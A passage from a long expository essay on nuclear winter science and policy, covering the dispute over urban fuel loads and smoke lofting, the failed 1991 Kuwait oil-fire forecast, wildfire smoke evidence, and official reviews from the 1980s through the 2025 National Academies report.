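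However, the simulated fire lasted only 40 minutes, while the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours, during which more air could reach the fuel. Reisner and colleagues replied that only the early burning matters for the climate, because paper and other fine fuels burn quickly and send up a strong pulse of heat, whereas furniture smoulders later and its smoke stays low. That may be true of the fire they simulated, but they accepted that it was not a firestorm, and a firestorm might keep lifting smoke for much longer.

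They then argued that a firestorm was unlikely in South Asia. Hiroshima was built largely of wood, while satellite images suggested that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete. The blast would knock down concrete buildings, and the rubble would smother fires. Nagasaki had no firestorm, though this was probably because of its uneven ground. Hess adds that Reisner's later simulations of a 100-kiloton explosion over Los Angeles and Chicago also produced no firestorm.

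Evidence about Indian buildings is limited, but it suggests that Toon's figures may be too high. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) cites a survey of 35 residential buildings in Kanpur in 1991 and 1992, which found an average of 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor. The lowest figure in Toon's range is 126 kilograms per square metre of ground, which would require such buildings to be about four storeys high and cover all the land. The survey left out vehicles, fuel stores and anything else outdoors, but these would have to contain a very large amount of fuel to make up the difference.

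### Moisture and the height of the plume

Robock and colleagues also objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated dry air. When a plume rises and cools, its water vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat, which pushes the plume higher. The Los Alamos team agreed that this needed more research, but argued that rain from these clouds could remove more soot than the 20 percent Mills had assumed.

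Rough arithmetic shows how much the moisture matters. Dry rising air cools by about 10 °C per kilometre, while the surrounding air is typically about 6 °C cooler for each kilometre of height, so a dry plume loses about 4 °C of its extra warmth per kilometre. To climb from 1 kilometre to the base of the tropical stratosphere at about 15, it has to start nearly 60 °C warmer than its surroundings. Simulated firestorm plumes are less than half that warm because they mix with the air around them, but they do reach the stratosphere when moisture is included. Robock's side therefore has the stronger case on height, though Los Alamos's question about rain inside the plume is still open.

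Wagman and colleagues at Livermore included moisture in their 2020 paper, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated individual plumes and fed the soot into a global model. When the fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, close to the load in the Atlanta suburb, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate did not change. When they burned 160 kilograms per square metre, and all hundred fires resembled the great firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled. ZME Science reported the cooling as 1 to 1.5 °C. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

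Livermore's result is better read as conditional on the fuel and the type of fire, though it is often described as lying between the other two. Livermore got roughly the Los Alamos result with suburban fuel, and a shorter-lived version of the Mills result with dense urban fuel and a firestorm. The 160 kilograms is the amount of fuel that burns, so the result doesn't test the Los Alamos claim that an oxygen-starved fire would burn only a small part of a heavy load.

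### How small differences become a tenfold gap

The soot estimate is the product of five factors, so modest differences in each one compound. The table calculates the soot from a hundred bombs using two sets of illustrative values. Neither set comes from one of the studies, but the first is chosen to give the 5 Tg estimated for the regional war.

| Factor | Higher case | Lower case |
|---|---|---|
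| Area burned (km²) | 1,300 | 800 |
| Fuel (kg per m²) | 300 | 190 |
| Share of fuel that burns | 80% | 50% |
| Share of burned fuel that becomes soot | 2% | 1.25% |
| Share of soot that stays above the rain | 80% | 50% |
| **Soot reaching the stratosphere (Tg)** | **5.0** | **0.48** |

In the higher case, 1,300 square kilometres with 300 kilograms of fuel per square metre hold 390 Tg of fuel. Of this, 312 Tg burns and produces 6.2 Tg of soot, of which 5 Tg stays up. Each of the five inputs is only about 1.6 times smaller in the lower case, a difference few specialists would call extreme, but together they make the final soot figure about 10.5 times smaller. Two careful groups could therefore disagree tenfold without either having made an obvious mistake.

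The studies disagree most about fuel, where the Atlanta suburb and the bottom of Toon's range differ by a factor of 14. The share of soot that gets high enough differs by a factor of about three. In the Mills runs, 60 to 70 percent of the soot survived the first two months, compared with a little over 20 percent of the Los Alamos soot. Soot yield narrows the gap, because Los Alamos assumed that all the burned fuel became soot. Fuel is also the factor that researchers could most easily measure.

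### New work in 2025 and 2026

In *COMBUST* (2025), Uhl, Cook and colleagues, including Toon and Robock, estimated the amount of burnable material in the United States. They combined satellite data, property records and estimates of building materials into a map with cells 250 metres across, counting buildings, their contents, cars and fuel stations. They estimated 16 to 24 tonnes per person, with a middle value of about 21, compared with the 11 tonnes Toon had assumed in 2007.

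American cities would not necessarily produce twice the soot, because single-family houses hold most of the fuel, while high-rises and skyscrapers account for only about 0.1 tonnes per person. Fuel per person is also lower in urban counties than in rural ones. Multiplying a national average by the population of a dense centre, as the older estimates roughly did, could therefore overstate the fuel where a firestorm is most likely. The new map makes it possible to check this block by block.

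Other recent studies model the climate and still choose the amount of soot in advance. In the December 2025 preprint *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues noted that modellers had paid little attention to the range between 5 and 150 Tg. They ran a Canadian climate model with 12 to 24 Tg of soot injected over the United States and Russia on 1 January. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres, and rain and settling removed it within a year.

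With 12 Tg, the world was about 0.4 °C warmer than normal in the first summer, because the soot heated the air, which sent more heat down to the ground. Singer had suggested in 1984 that smoke might warm the surface, and in this model it did, but only briefly and with small amounts of soot. Cooling followed, averaging about 0.2 °C with 12 Tg and 0.6 °C with 24 Tg in years six to fifteen, so doubling the soot roughly tripled the later cooling. The model represents the stratosphere coarsely and does not simulate the growth of soot particles, so the warm summer needs to be confirmed with other models.

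The effects depend on where the smoke is released as well as how much there is. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues reported that smoke from a small war in the tropics would destroy more ozone than smoke from a large war further north. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Its skin-cancer estimates are still based on simulations with 5 and 150 Tg of soot.

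The dispute between Los Alamos and the Rutgers and Colorado scientists has therefore not advanced since the 2019 exchange and the Livermore study. Hess listed three kinds of research that would narrow it: surveys of building contents, tests of whether modern materials burn, and fire simulations that include moisture and soot chemistry. The American fuel map supplies some of the survey data, but studying the regional war requires surveys of Indian and Pakistani cities.

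## Evidence from real fires, including Kuwait in 1991

Surveys of buildings could show how much material in a city would burn, but not how much of it would become soot or how high the soot would rise. To learn about the soot, researchers have studied the bombed cities of the Second World War, deliberately burned forest plots, the oil well fires in Kuwait, and recent wildfires whose smoke reached the stratosphere. Each provides measurements for part of the sequence from explosion to failed harvest, but none covers all of it.

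### Bombed cities and planned burns

The bombing raids of World War II are the closest match to the fires of a nuclear war because they burned cities. Incendiary raids count as evidence alongside the two atomic ones because the smoke comes from the fire, whatever started it. Robock and Zambri (2018), in *Did smoke from city fires in World War II cause global cooling?*, found that American bombers burned 461 square kilometres in 69 Japanese cities between 3 February and 9 August 1945. Hiroshima and Nagasaki produced less than 5 percent of the smoke, according to Transform Defence's *Did bombing during second world war cool global temperatures?* (2018), a reprint of an article by Robock.

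Robock and Zambri could not formally detect a cooling caused by smoke from the Japanese cities burned in 1945, although temperature records were consistent with the 0.1 to 0.2 °C of global cooling they expected. *Did Smoke from Burning Japanese Cities in 1945 Cause Global Cooling?*, a summary of their research, reports that land temperatures were 0.2 °C below the 1940 to 1944 average in 1945 and 0.1 °C below it in 1946. But global temperature can change that much from one year to the next without any fires. Wartime measurements of sea surface temperature are also unreliable, and nobody knows how much smoke reached the stratosphere.

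They added that this does not invalidate nuclear winter theory, since a nuclear war would produce far more smoke. They are right, but cooling too small to detect cannot support the theory either. The raids on Japan burned about a third of the 1,300 square kilometres that Toon's group assumed would burn in a hundred-bomb war, but the cooling expected from the raids was only about a tenth of the 1 to 1.5 °C that Livermore calculated for a hundred firestorms. Burned area alone is therefore a poor guide to cooling.

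Planned forest burns are much smaller, but researchers know when they will start and can have aircraft waiting. Smoke both scatters and absorbs the light it intercepts, and researchers can measure the share of each. Hobbs and Radke list several such measurements in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (1992). Smoke from burning vegetation, which Radke and others had sampled by 1988, absorbed 17 percent of the light it intercepted, whereas smoke from a burning pool of jet fuel absorbed 68 percent. For cities, which contain both wood and petroleum products, the TTAPS group assumed 35 to 40 percent in 1990. That is a sensible intermediate value, but nobody had measured it in a burning city.

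### The forecast of January 1991

Kuwait gave researchers much larger fires to study. Iraq invaded the country in August 1990 and threatened that autumn to set fire to all 363 of its productive oil wells. Iraqi forces began lighting wells when allied bombing started on 16 January 1991, according to GulfLINK, a US government website on the war. On 22 January, when only a small part of the oil fields was burning, Sagan appeared on the ABC news programme *Nightline*.

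Sagan told viewers that the effects would be very similar to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which caused crop failures and hunger in 1816, the "year without a summer". Zimmer (1992), in the science magazine *Discover*, quotes him as saying that a similar outcome "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere.

Singer, who had challenged the early nuclear winter models in 1984, disagreed with him on the programme. Singer said the smoke would rise about 3,000 feet (900 metres) and that rain would remove it after three to five days, according to *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018), an article on the conservative website American Thinker.

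Sagan's forecast relied on reasoning from nuclear winter research. The soot would rise by self-lofting, and the higher it rose, the farther east the wind would carry it before it fell. Rain would remove some soot every day, but the wells would replace it for as long as they burned, which some early estimates put at up to three years. Turco calculated that a significant amount of smoke might reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. He expected the Middle East to cool by as much as 5 °F (about 3 °C) on average.

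The greatest danger was to the monsoon. In summer the Tibetan plateau heats up, the air above it rises, and moist ocean air replaces it, bringing rain. If smoke cooled the plateau by even a couple of degrees, it might stop the rain that hundreds of millions of people depended on.

*A Weapon Beyond Control*, published in the Los Angeles Times on 30 January 1991, put the forecast in writing and was more careful than the broadcast. It said the smoke "might well" stretch over all of South Asia and could cover perhaps 20 to 40 percent of the Northern Hemisphere. It acknowledged that nobody could be certain of the cooling, and that the smoke would not rise as high as Tambora's particles and could not reach the ozone layer. It still called the danger to food supplies likely enough to affect the war plans of both sides. It urged Iraq to reconsider lighting the wells, since many of the countries at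 risk were Islamic, and the coalition to avoid bombing large numbers of oil and gas facilities. Iraq lit the wells anyway, so the forecast could be tested.

Other scientists expected smaller effects. Birks, Crutzen's co-author in 1982, said the effects would be significant only if 300 to 500 wells burned for months (Roylance 1991, *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire*). Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist at the research company Pacific-Sierra, used lower smoke estimates than Turco. MacCracken of Livermore expected severe pollution, but only locally, according to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*.

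| Forecaster | Height of the smoke | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Turco | Possibly the upper troposphere | Frost, drought and failed harvests in South Asia, perhaps beyond |
| Birks | — | Patchy clouds as far as India, with frost where they lingered |
| Small | Mostly about 3 km | Smaller than Turco's |
| Singer | About 1 km | Smoke gone in 3 to 5 days |
| MacCracken | — | Like a bad day at Los Angeles airport |
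| **Observed** | Mostly about 3 km, at most 6 | Darkness and cooling around the Gulf; the monsoon arrived |

### What the aircraft found

The Kuwait fires peaked in late February as the Iraqi army fled. Hobbs and Radke count 749 wells, storage tanks and refineries damaged or destroyed, 610 of them on fire. They flew through the smoke in two research aircraft from 16 May to 12 June. They never found smoke above about 6 kilometres, even after it had travelled 1,600 kilometres over two days. The stratosphere in that region begins at about 13 kilometres.

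Near the fires, the effects resembled those in the models. Only about 10 percent of sunlight got through the thickest parts of the plume. Bahrain, about 400 kilometres away, was about 4 °C colder than normal in May 1991, its coldest May in 35 years. Zimmer reports that Kuwait was sometimes 20 °F (about 11 °C) colder than usual. Turco's forecast for the Middle East was therefore about right.

The forecast for the rest of Asia was wrong. Hobbs and Radke judged that the effects beyond the Gulf were probably small and that those on the global climate were insignificant. Torres, Bhartia and Larko reported in *Space View of the 1991 Gulf War Kuwaiti Oil Fires* (2014) that the plume at times crossed the Sahara and reached the North Atlantic, but at that distance it was too thin to matter for the climate.

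Zimmer describes a later Livermore simulation by Thomas Sullivan in which smoke reached parts of India that had heavy rain, and reached Bangladesh around the time of a cyclone that killed 140,000 people. Sullivan suggested only that this needed more investigation. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June 1991 and a warm spell in the Pacific made it hard to isolate any lasting effect of the smoke.

The forecast failed partly because the fires produced much less soot than Sagan's side had expected. Birks had assumed that 2 million barrels of burning oil a day would produce a million tonnes of soot in a month, or roughly 17 kilograms per barrel. Hobbs and Radke found more than twice as much oil burning, 4.6 million barrels a day, but only about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, or 0.7 kilograms per barrel. Aircraft measurements disagreed, however, and a British team that flew in March had reported 17,500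 tonnes a day. Hobbs and Radke attributed much of the difference to the British having counted all the particles as soot, when about 40 percent of their mass was salt and sulphate.

The smoke also stayed low. The noon sun heated it at a rate of about 25 °C per day, which made it rise somewhat, but layers of warm, stable air above kept it from rising far. Rain removed it within days because its particles attracted water. Turco and his colleagues had assumed that oily soot would repel water and that 75 to 90 percent of it would survive the first rain. The Kuwaiti smoke probably attracted water partly because it contained salt from the brine that gushed out with the oil, and the smoke of most burning cities would contain much less salt.

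Those who had dismissed the danger also made mistakes. The smoke rose several times higher than Singer had said, although he was right that it would not last. Before the fires spread, an oil engineer quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Nuclear Winter’ Fears Unfounded* put the worst case at 1 to 2 million barrels a day, less than half the actual rate. *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait* (Bakan et al., 1991) came closest, simulating 4 °C of cooling around the Gulf and no weakening of the monsoon with a three-dimensional climate model. But Hobbs and Radke cite it for worst-case soot emissions about 20 times what they measured, so the match may be partly luck.

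Turco blamed television for some of the confusion. He told Zimmer that in a short interview the qualifications drop out and "you get saddled with one prediction". His explanation has some merit, since Sagan spoke for about two minutes on *Nightline*. But Sagan had time to compare the fires with Tambora and say that famine seemed to be coming, and he could have used some of that time to say how unsure he was.

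Sagan later admitted the error in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*. In the passage as quoted on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, he wrote that it had been pitch black at noon and that temperatures had dropped 4 to 6 °C over the Gulf, but that "not much smoke reached stratospheric altitudes and Asia was spared". The written forecast had only required smoke to rise high enough to cross Asia, not to reach the stratosphere. Sagan's emphasis on the stratosphere made the error sound narrower than it was, because the forecast had also been wrong about the amount of soot and how well it would survive rain.

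### How far Kuwait tests nuclear winter

Sagan's critics treated Kuwait as a failed test of nuclear winter. Turco told Zimmer that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant" because the wells would produce less than 1 percent as much smoke. But he had used the same methods on a smaller scale for Kuwait, so the failed forecast counts against those methods, and especially against the inputs that both calculations shared.

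The Kuwaiti fires differed from a burning city mainly in how concentrated their heat was. A barrel of oil releases about 6 gigajoules, so burning 4.6 million barrels a day gives off about 320 gigawatts. A firestorm that burned 40 kilograms of wood per square metre in six hours over 13 square kilometres, the area burned at Hiroshima, would give off about 390 gigawatts. All the Kuwaiti fires together therefore released heat about as fast as one modest firestorm, but they were spread over several oil fields, so no single column of hot air could form. Kuwait shows that a large amount of black smoke will not necessarily lift itself out of the lower atmosphere if the fire below is too weak to start it rising, but it cannot show how high the smoke of a firestorm would rise.

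The soot measurements are more relevant to burning cities. The 1990 TTAPS paper assumed that about 6 percent of burning petroleum would become soot. In the merged plumes from the Kuwaiti wells, the figure was only 0.3 to 0.6 percent. But Hobbs and Radke thought burning pools of oil were a better guide to a nuclear war, and two pools in Kuwait gave 1.6 and 2.8 percent. Petroleum supplied about a third of the soot in the 1990 estimate, so using the average of the two pools would lower the total by about a fifth, which is modest given that the estimate ranged from 20 to 290 Tg.

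The smoke was less black than experts on oil fires had expected, but about as black as the smoke in the TTAPS calculation. Each gram absorbed as much light as falls on 1.3 to 1.8 square metres, compared with the 2 square metres TTAPS had used. As Sagan pointed out in *Science* in 1991, the fires support the claim that thick smoke darkens and cools the ground beneath it. But they count against his group's judgement of how much smoke there would be and how long it would last.

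### Wildfire smoke in the stratosphere

Unlike the Kuwaiti smoke, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia in the summer of 2017 rose to 23 kilometres and stayed in the stratosphere for eight months, according to Eco-Business' *‘Small’ nuclear war could bring global cooling*. Thunderstorms created by the fires carried it most of the way, and sunlight then lifted it further. CIRES, an environmental research institute at the University of Colorado, notes that scientists had predicted this rise in the 1980s. Toon and Robock were among the researchers who analysed the plume.

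The 2017 plume contained about 300,000 tons of smoke, of which 6,000 tons, or 2 percent, was soot, according to Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher*. The Kuwaiti wells had produced that much soot in less than two days. The starting height of smoke can therefore matter far more than its quantity, as the three-dimensional models had suggested. The plume also gave researchers a real case for checking how their models represent rising smoke.

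The Canadian fires tested the models only at a very small scale. The standard scenario for a hundred-bomb war puts 5 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere, about 800 times as much as those fires did. Even the Australian fires of 2019, which sent up about three times as much smoke as the Canadian ones, produced about 0.02 Tg of soot. No wildfire plume has been thick enough to show whether a large mass of soot would stay up for years, as the models calculate.

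In an online discussion titled after a later study of the 2017 plume, *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*, a critic argued that chemical reactions in sunlight would stop smoke lasting as long as TTAPS had assumed, and called plumes that reach the stratosphere rare outliers. The first objection is hard to settle with wildfires, because only 2 percent of the Canadian smoke was soot, while the recent climate models use pure soot. Smoke from a city would probably fall between the two. Its higher soot content would make it absorb more sunlight and rise faster than forest smoke, but the tar and other organic matter mixed with the soot might break down as they did in the forest smoke.

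The more serious objection is that such plumes are rare. Most forest fires do not send smoke into the stratosphere, and the ones that do need intense heat and the right weather. In the hundred-bomb calculations that produced years of cooling, every fire sends smoke that high. Wildfires show that a very hot fire sometimes does this, but not how often a burning city would. They also cannot show how much soot a city would produce, because forests contain no concrete, plastics or vehicles.

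## Official assessments and the effect on arms policy

Observations of real fires left the main inputs to the models uncertain, so governments and scientific bodies appointed experts to judge the existing evidence. Four reviews came out between December 1984 and March 1986, and a United Nations study followed in 1988. The reviewers mostly agreed on the physics but disagreed about how to report a danger of unknown size and how governments should respond to it.

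### The reviews of the 1980s

The Defense Department requested the first review at the start of 1983, some months before TTAPS went public. The National Research Council, which does most of the National Academy of Sciences' work for the government, was to assess how a nuclear war might change the atmosphere, but not how it might affect living things. The Defense Nuclear Agency paid for the study. George Carrier, a Harvard applied mathematician, led the 18-member committee (National Research Council, 1985), which included two retired vice admirals, Toon and Turco of TTAPS, and Birks, Crutzen's co-author. The committee thanked Ackerman and Pollack for contributions, so Sagan was the only TTAPS author with no acknowledged part in the work.

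In the National Research Council's baseline war, half of the world's roughly 50,000 nuclear weapons exploded, with a total yield of about 6,500 megatons. The committee assumed that the other half would be destroyed, shot down, faulty or held in reserve, and thought this estimate was accurate to within a factor of two.

According to Weinberger's 1985 Defense Department report to Congress, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, the committee started from the one-dimensional TTAPS analysis. Its method and membership meant it could not independently check TTAPS. It concluded that a major war could disturb the atmosphere dramatically for at least a few weeks, and that estimates of the smoke and its fate were very uncertain. Frank Press, the council's chairman, wrote in a covering letter that much of the basic information "simply does not exist". He called the report an interim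 statement and regretted that it contained no "simple, unqualified finding". A year earlier, Sagan had written in *Foreign Affairs* that the panel had come to similar conclusions. It agreed with him that the effects could be severe, but it was much less confident.

SCOPE's international study appeared in 1985 in two volumes, one on the atmosphere and one on ecology and farming. In the first, *Physical and Atmospheric Effects*, the scientists said they had chosen a "middle ground" between "minimum" and "worst case" assumptions. They assumed that about 6,000 megatons would explode in more than 12,000 warheads, half of what NATO and the Warsaw Pact had. If a quarter or a little more of the burnable material in cities caught fire, and rain removed 30 to 50 percent of the smoke on the first day, 50 to 150 Tg of smoke would remain, containing about 30 Tg of soot.

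That much soot over the northern middle latitudes would cut sunlight at the ground by at least 90 percent. After a war between spring and early autumn, land under dense patches of smoke could cool by 20 to 40 °C within days, and average summer temperatures could fall to autumn or early winter levels for weeks. After a winter war, the weather in many places might be hard to tell from that of an ordinary severe winter.

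SCOPE's 30 Tg of soot is in the middle of the range that TTAPS assumed in 1983, and a fifth of the 150 Tg that today's modellers use for a superpower war. SCOPE's scientists called the share of soot removed by early rain a major uncertainty in every assessment then available, but judged that the uncertainties probably did not affect the general character of the result. That judgment was reasonable for the climate models but less safe for the smoke estimates, which were based on much smaller fires.

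SCOPE also estimated that fewer than a hundred urban areas held 25 to 30 percent of the developed world's combustible material. This supported the premise of the TTAPS scenario of a war against 100 cities, that a small part of the arsenal could ignite a large part of the fuel, but it did not support the amount of smoke TTAPS had calculated for that scenario.

### The Pentagon's answer

Congress required the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, to submit a report by 1 March 1985 with a review of the science and a "thorough evaluation" of what the findings meant for nuclear strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence. The report also had to cover how the department would act on that evaluation and how the Soviet Union was using the research.

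The scientific part of Weinberger's report was fair. It accepted that a major attack could darken and cool the ground roughly as TTAPS had described. It explained the limits of a one-dimensional model, acknowledged that TTAPS had pointed out that its model left out the oceans, and called such a model a valuable research tool. It also described early three-dimensional results, some of which made the danger look smaller and others larger. But it said that nobody could yet predict, even roughly, how cold it would get or whether the climatic effects would matter as much as the explosions.

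Their most specific evidence came from a study that the department had funded. R. D. Small and B. W. Bush of Pacific-Sierra Research analysed 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, each with its own weather, vegetation and fire spread. Their estimate of wildfire smoke was lower than that of TTAPS by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. Forests supplied 81 of the 210 Tg of smoke in the TTAPS baseline, so either estimate would reduce the total to about 130 Tg. The darkness would decrease proportionally less, because SCOPE estimated that only about a tenth of wildland smoke is soot. The department had challenged the TTAPS input most open to criticism, but the smoke from cities, which mattered more, remained as uncertain as before.

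The policy conclusion did not depend on how severe the climatic effects would be. The basic policy was to prevent nuclear war, which required a strong American deterrent. Weinberger wrote in the preface that after each of several earlier alarms about global effects of nuclear weapons, officials had concluded that this policy would be sound even if the effect proved very widespread and very severe. He said the same was true now. On that reasoning, further research could not change the policy, and evaluating the findings served little purpose. According to Scouras and colleagues, Congress asked the department to do the report again in 1986.

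The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published its own review in March 1986. Its staff read the literature and interviewed scientists and policy analysts inside and outside the government. They described the science, the research under way and the possible implications for strategy, arms control and foreign policy, and they noted that there was no consensus.

The 1988 UN study was less cautious. Experts appointed by the secretary-general concluded that a major nuclear war carried a high risk of disrupting the environment worldwide, and that famine could follow in countries that took no part.

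Few scientists worked on nuclear winter, and they often assessed one another's results. Turco's *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1986) surveyed the new studies, including the National Research Council report he had helped write. Scouras and colleagues worry that journals face the same problem, because the only competent referees may come from the small group whose work they are judging.

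### Whether the warning changed policy

A House subcommittee held a hearing on Crutzen and Birks's work in September 1982, before the TTAPS study was finished. Sagan, other researchers and their critics testified several times in 1984 and 1985, and a 1985 law required the United States to hold talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies.

President Reagan repeated the idea in a New York Times interview in February 1985. He said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no victor, because it would wipe out the earth as people knew it, and he recalled past natural disasters that had brought snow in July. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader the next month, told an interviewer in 2000 that the American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The research could have reached him through Velikhov, one of his advisers, who had spoken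 on the satellite link from Moscow in 1983.

These statements show that both leaders had heard the warning, but not that it changed a decision. Gorbachev spoke fifteen years after taking office, when the arms cuts were already his achievement and a moral motive reflected well on him. According to Scouras and colleagues, Reagan used nuclear winter to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative. A shield that stopped warheads would also prevent the fires they start. Weinberger's preface similarly presented missile defence as a way to reduce and perhaps one day remove the threat of nuclear devastation, whereas Sagan had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same calculation.

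The Soviet government treated nuclear winter as proven and cited it against the American idea of a limited nuclear war. Leon Goure, an American political scientist, told a congressional hearing that Soviet sources drew only one policy conclusion from it, that the United States should accept all Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that it had influenced Soviet military doctrine or civil defence planning. American intelligence analysts also concluded that Moscow was using the idea for political purposes abroad. Weinberger went further and wrote that the Soviets had only repeated American analysis, which was not quite fair to Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, who had run the first three-dimensional simulation. Goure's evidence is stronger, but it dates from the mid-1980s and cannot show what Gorbachev's government thought later.

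Each government cited nuclear winter in support of what it already wanted. Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that the idea had a significant impact on the American and Soviet arms reductions of the later 1980s. Some nuclear winter scientists have said it was a major factor in ending the Cold War or in the cuts that followed, a claim Scouras and colleagues call particularly speculative.

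The terms of the 1991 strategic arms treaty also suggest that fear of nuclear winter did not drive the negotiators. The treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, three times the top of the range that Sagan had proposed as a threshold for the whole world. If that fear had driven the negotiators, one would expect a lower limit or at least some restriction on aiming at cities.

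Scouras and colleagues based this finding on published papers, hearings and declassified documents, and did not look for classified studies. A change in war plans, such as a decision to strike fewer targets near cities, would probably not show up in that material. The word "definitive" also sets a high standard. A warning can add to a leader's existing dislike of nuclear weapons without leaving any record, and nothing in their review rules that out. On the public record, the safest reading is that nuclear winter gave politicians an argument but is not known to have reversed any decision.

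### Why the research stopped

Scouras and colleagues counted the main scientific and policy publications by year. The number peaked soon after the TTAPS paper, fell to one or two a year by 1987, and stayed close to zero from 1994 until 2007. They offer four explanations for the loss of official interest and think the end of the Cold War was the most important.

As the Cold War ended, a large nuclear war came to seem very unlikely, arsenals shrank, and agencies moved their grants to other subjects. This explains why nuclear winter research did not recover in the 1990s. But most of the fall in publications came by 1987, when the Soviet Union was still intact and the arsenals were near their largest, so something else must have started the decline. Part of the reason may be that the pioneering calculations had been done and three-dimensional models had answered many of the early objections.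 The end of the Cold War also does not explain why official interest stayed low in the 2000s, when India, Pakistan and North Korea were building up their arsenals.

Only very deep cuts by every nuclear power would have removed the danger of nuclear winter with certainty. Officials dismissed such cuts as unrealistic or even dangerous because there was no reliable way to check that everyone had complied. They were also wary of changing targets to spare cities, because they did not know how that would affect deterrence. Many in the Defense Department believed that deterrence needed a large arsenal. Some argued that nuclear winter strengthened deterrence by making war more terrible, so no remedy was needed. Scouras and colleagues point out that a government that believed this would want to publicise the danger, but the United States does not, perhaps because it might then look too frightened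 to use its own weapons.

Nobody can test the whole sequence from explosion to failed harvest, and the studies disagreed. This uncertainty alone is a weak explanation for officials' reluctance to fund research, since governments often do so precisely because a question is open. The explanation is stronger when combined with the lack of a workable remedy. Officials who could not act on the answer had little reason to pay for it, and citing the uncertainty was a convenient way to dismiss the subject.

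The most severe predictions seemed to suit scientists who already opposed nuclear weapons, which gave some officials an excuse to ignore the predictions. Scouras and colleagues say that most of the scientists stayed out of politics, and that the idea that the science was solely political has been largely discredited. Officials who rejected deep cuts in nuclear arsenals would have had other reasons to set the findings aside, even if Sagan had never written for *Parade*.

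The loss of official interest also changed who funded the research. In the 1980s the money came mainly from government bodies such as the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the Defense Nuclear Agency. Later studies had funding from Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons, a Swiss foreign ministry task force on disarmament and the foundation Open Philanthropy, while the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories, funded the Los Alamos and Livermore work. Studies with disarmament funding have generally found large effects, Los Alamos found small ones, and Livermore's result depended on the fuel. This pattern does not show that funding decided any result, but it makes it harder for an outsider to find a study that neither side has a reason to distrust.

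Scouras and colleagues, whose laboratory does much of its research for the Defense Department, also reject the remedy that Sagan proposed. They think the world will not become safe from nuclear winter in their lifetimes and that nuclear retaliation has no substitute as a deterrent. They recommended a federally funded research programme over continuing as before, hedging with measures such as food stocks and changed targeting, or making deep arms cuts. They concede that governments could use more research as a reason to delay, which is the main objection to their proposal.

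### The National Academies report of 2025

Congress ordered a new review in the defence authorisation act for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. In the first phase, committee members with access to classified information evaluated computer models of the smoke that nuclear explosions and their fires would produce. In the second, they reviewed the open research on every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. Congress had excluded radioactive fallout from the review.

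The committee arranged its findings along what it called a causal pathway, the chain from explosion to failed harvest, extended to include ecosystems, health, economies and the gases from the fires. Each step takes its inputs from the one before, so the uncertainty grows at each step.

The committee defined four wars for other researchers to model: 2,000 warheads in an exchange between major powers, 400 in a moderate exchange, 150 between regional powers, and a single explosion. It assumed that each country would use about half its stockpile and hold the rest in reserve against other enemies. Earlier reviews had made similar assumptions, so most of the difference between the wars in the table comes from the shrinking arsenals.

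| Review | Warheads in the main or largest war | Yield (megatons) | Share of arsenals used |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | 10,400 | 5,000 | Over a third, by yield |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 25,000 | 6,500 | Half |
| SCOPE, 1985 | More than 12,000 | 6,000 | Half |
| National Academies, 2025 | 2,000 | — | About half |

The largest war scenario in the 2025 report uses 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the 4,400-warhead attack on cities assumed in the usual estimate of 150 Tg of soot. Scaling that estimate by the number of warheads gives about 70 Tg. The committee wants future scenarios to mix urban and non-urban targets, and a realistic war of that kind could produce well below 70 Tg.

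The 2025 committee had more confidence in the climate models than in any of their inputs. It found the largest uncertainties in the fires and their emissions, and in human behaviour, both in how a war would be fought and in how farmers, markets and governments would respond. Nobody knows whether a blast wave would mostly put out fires or spread them, how collapsed buildings burn, what share of the smoke is soot, or how much of it rain would remove. The committee called it a paradox that policymakers most need answers about human behaviour, where uncertainty is among the largest.

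The 2025 National Academies report contains no central estimate. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not link the four wars it considered to outcomes. It concluded that compounding uncertainties, missing data and unvalidated models "fundamentally constrain" precise figures for any given war. This is a sound reason for refusing a precise figure, but a weaker one for giving no range. SCOPE gave a middle estimate in 1985 using much cruder models, and labelled the estimate's weak points. The 2025 summary gives a worst case in which plankton lose up to 50 percent of their light, but no likely value. Without a central estimate, the committee also did not have to choose between Los Alamos and its critics.

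The committee did not specify a season for its war scenarios, and said that past studies had found little seasonal difference in the effects. That may be true for soot that stays in the stratosphere for years, but it conflicts with the 1984 NCAR runs and SCOPE's summary, both of which gave much milder effects for a winter war.

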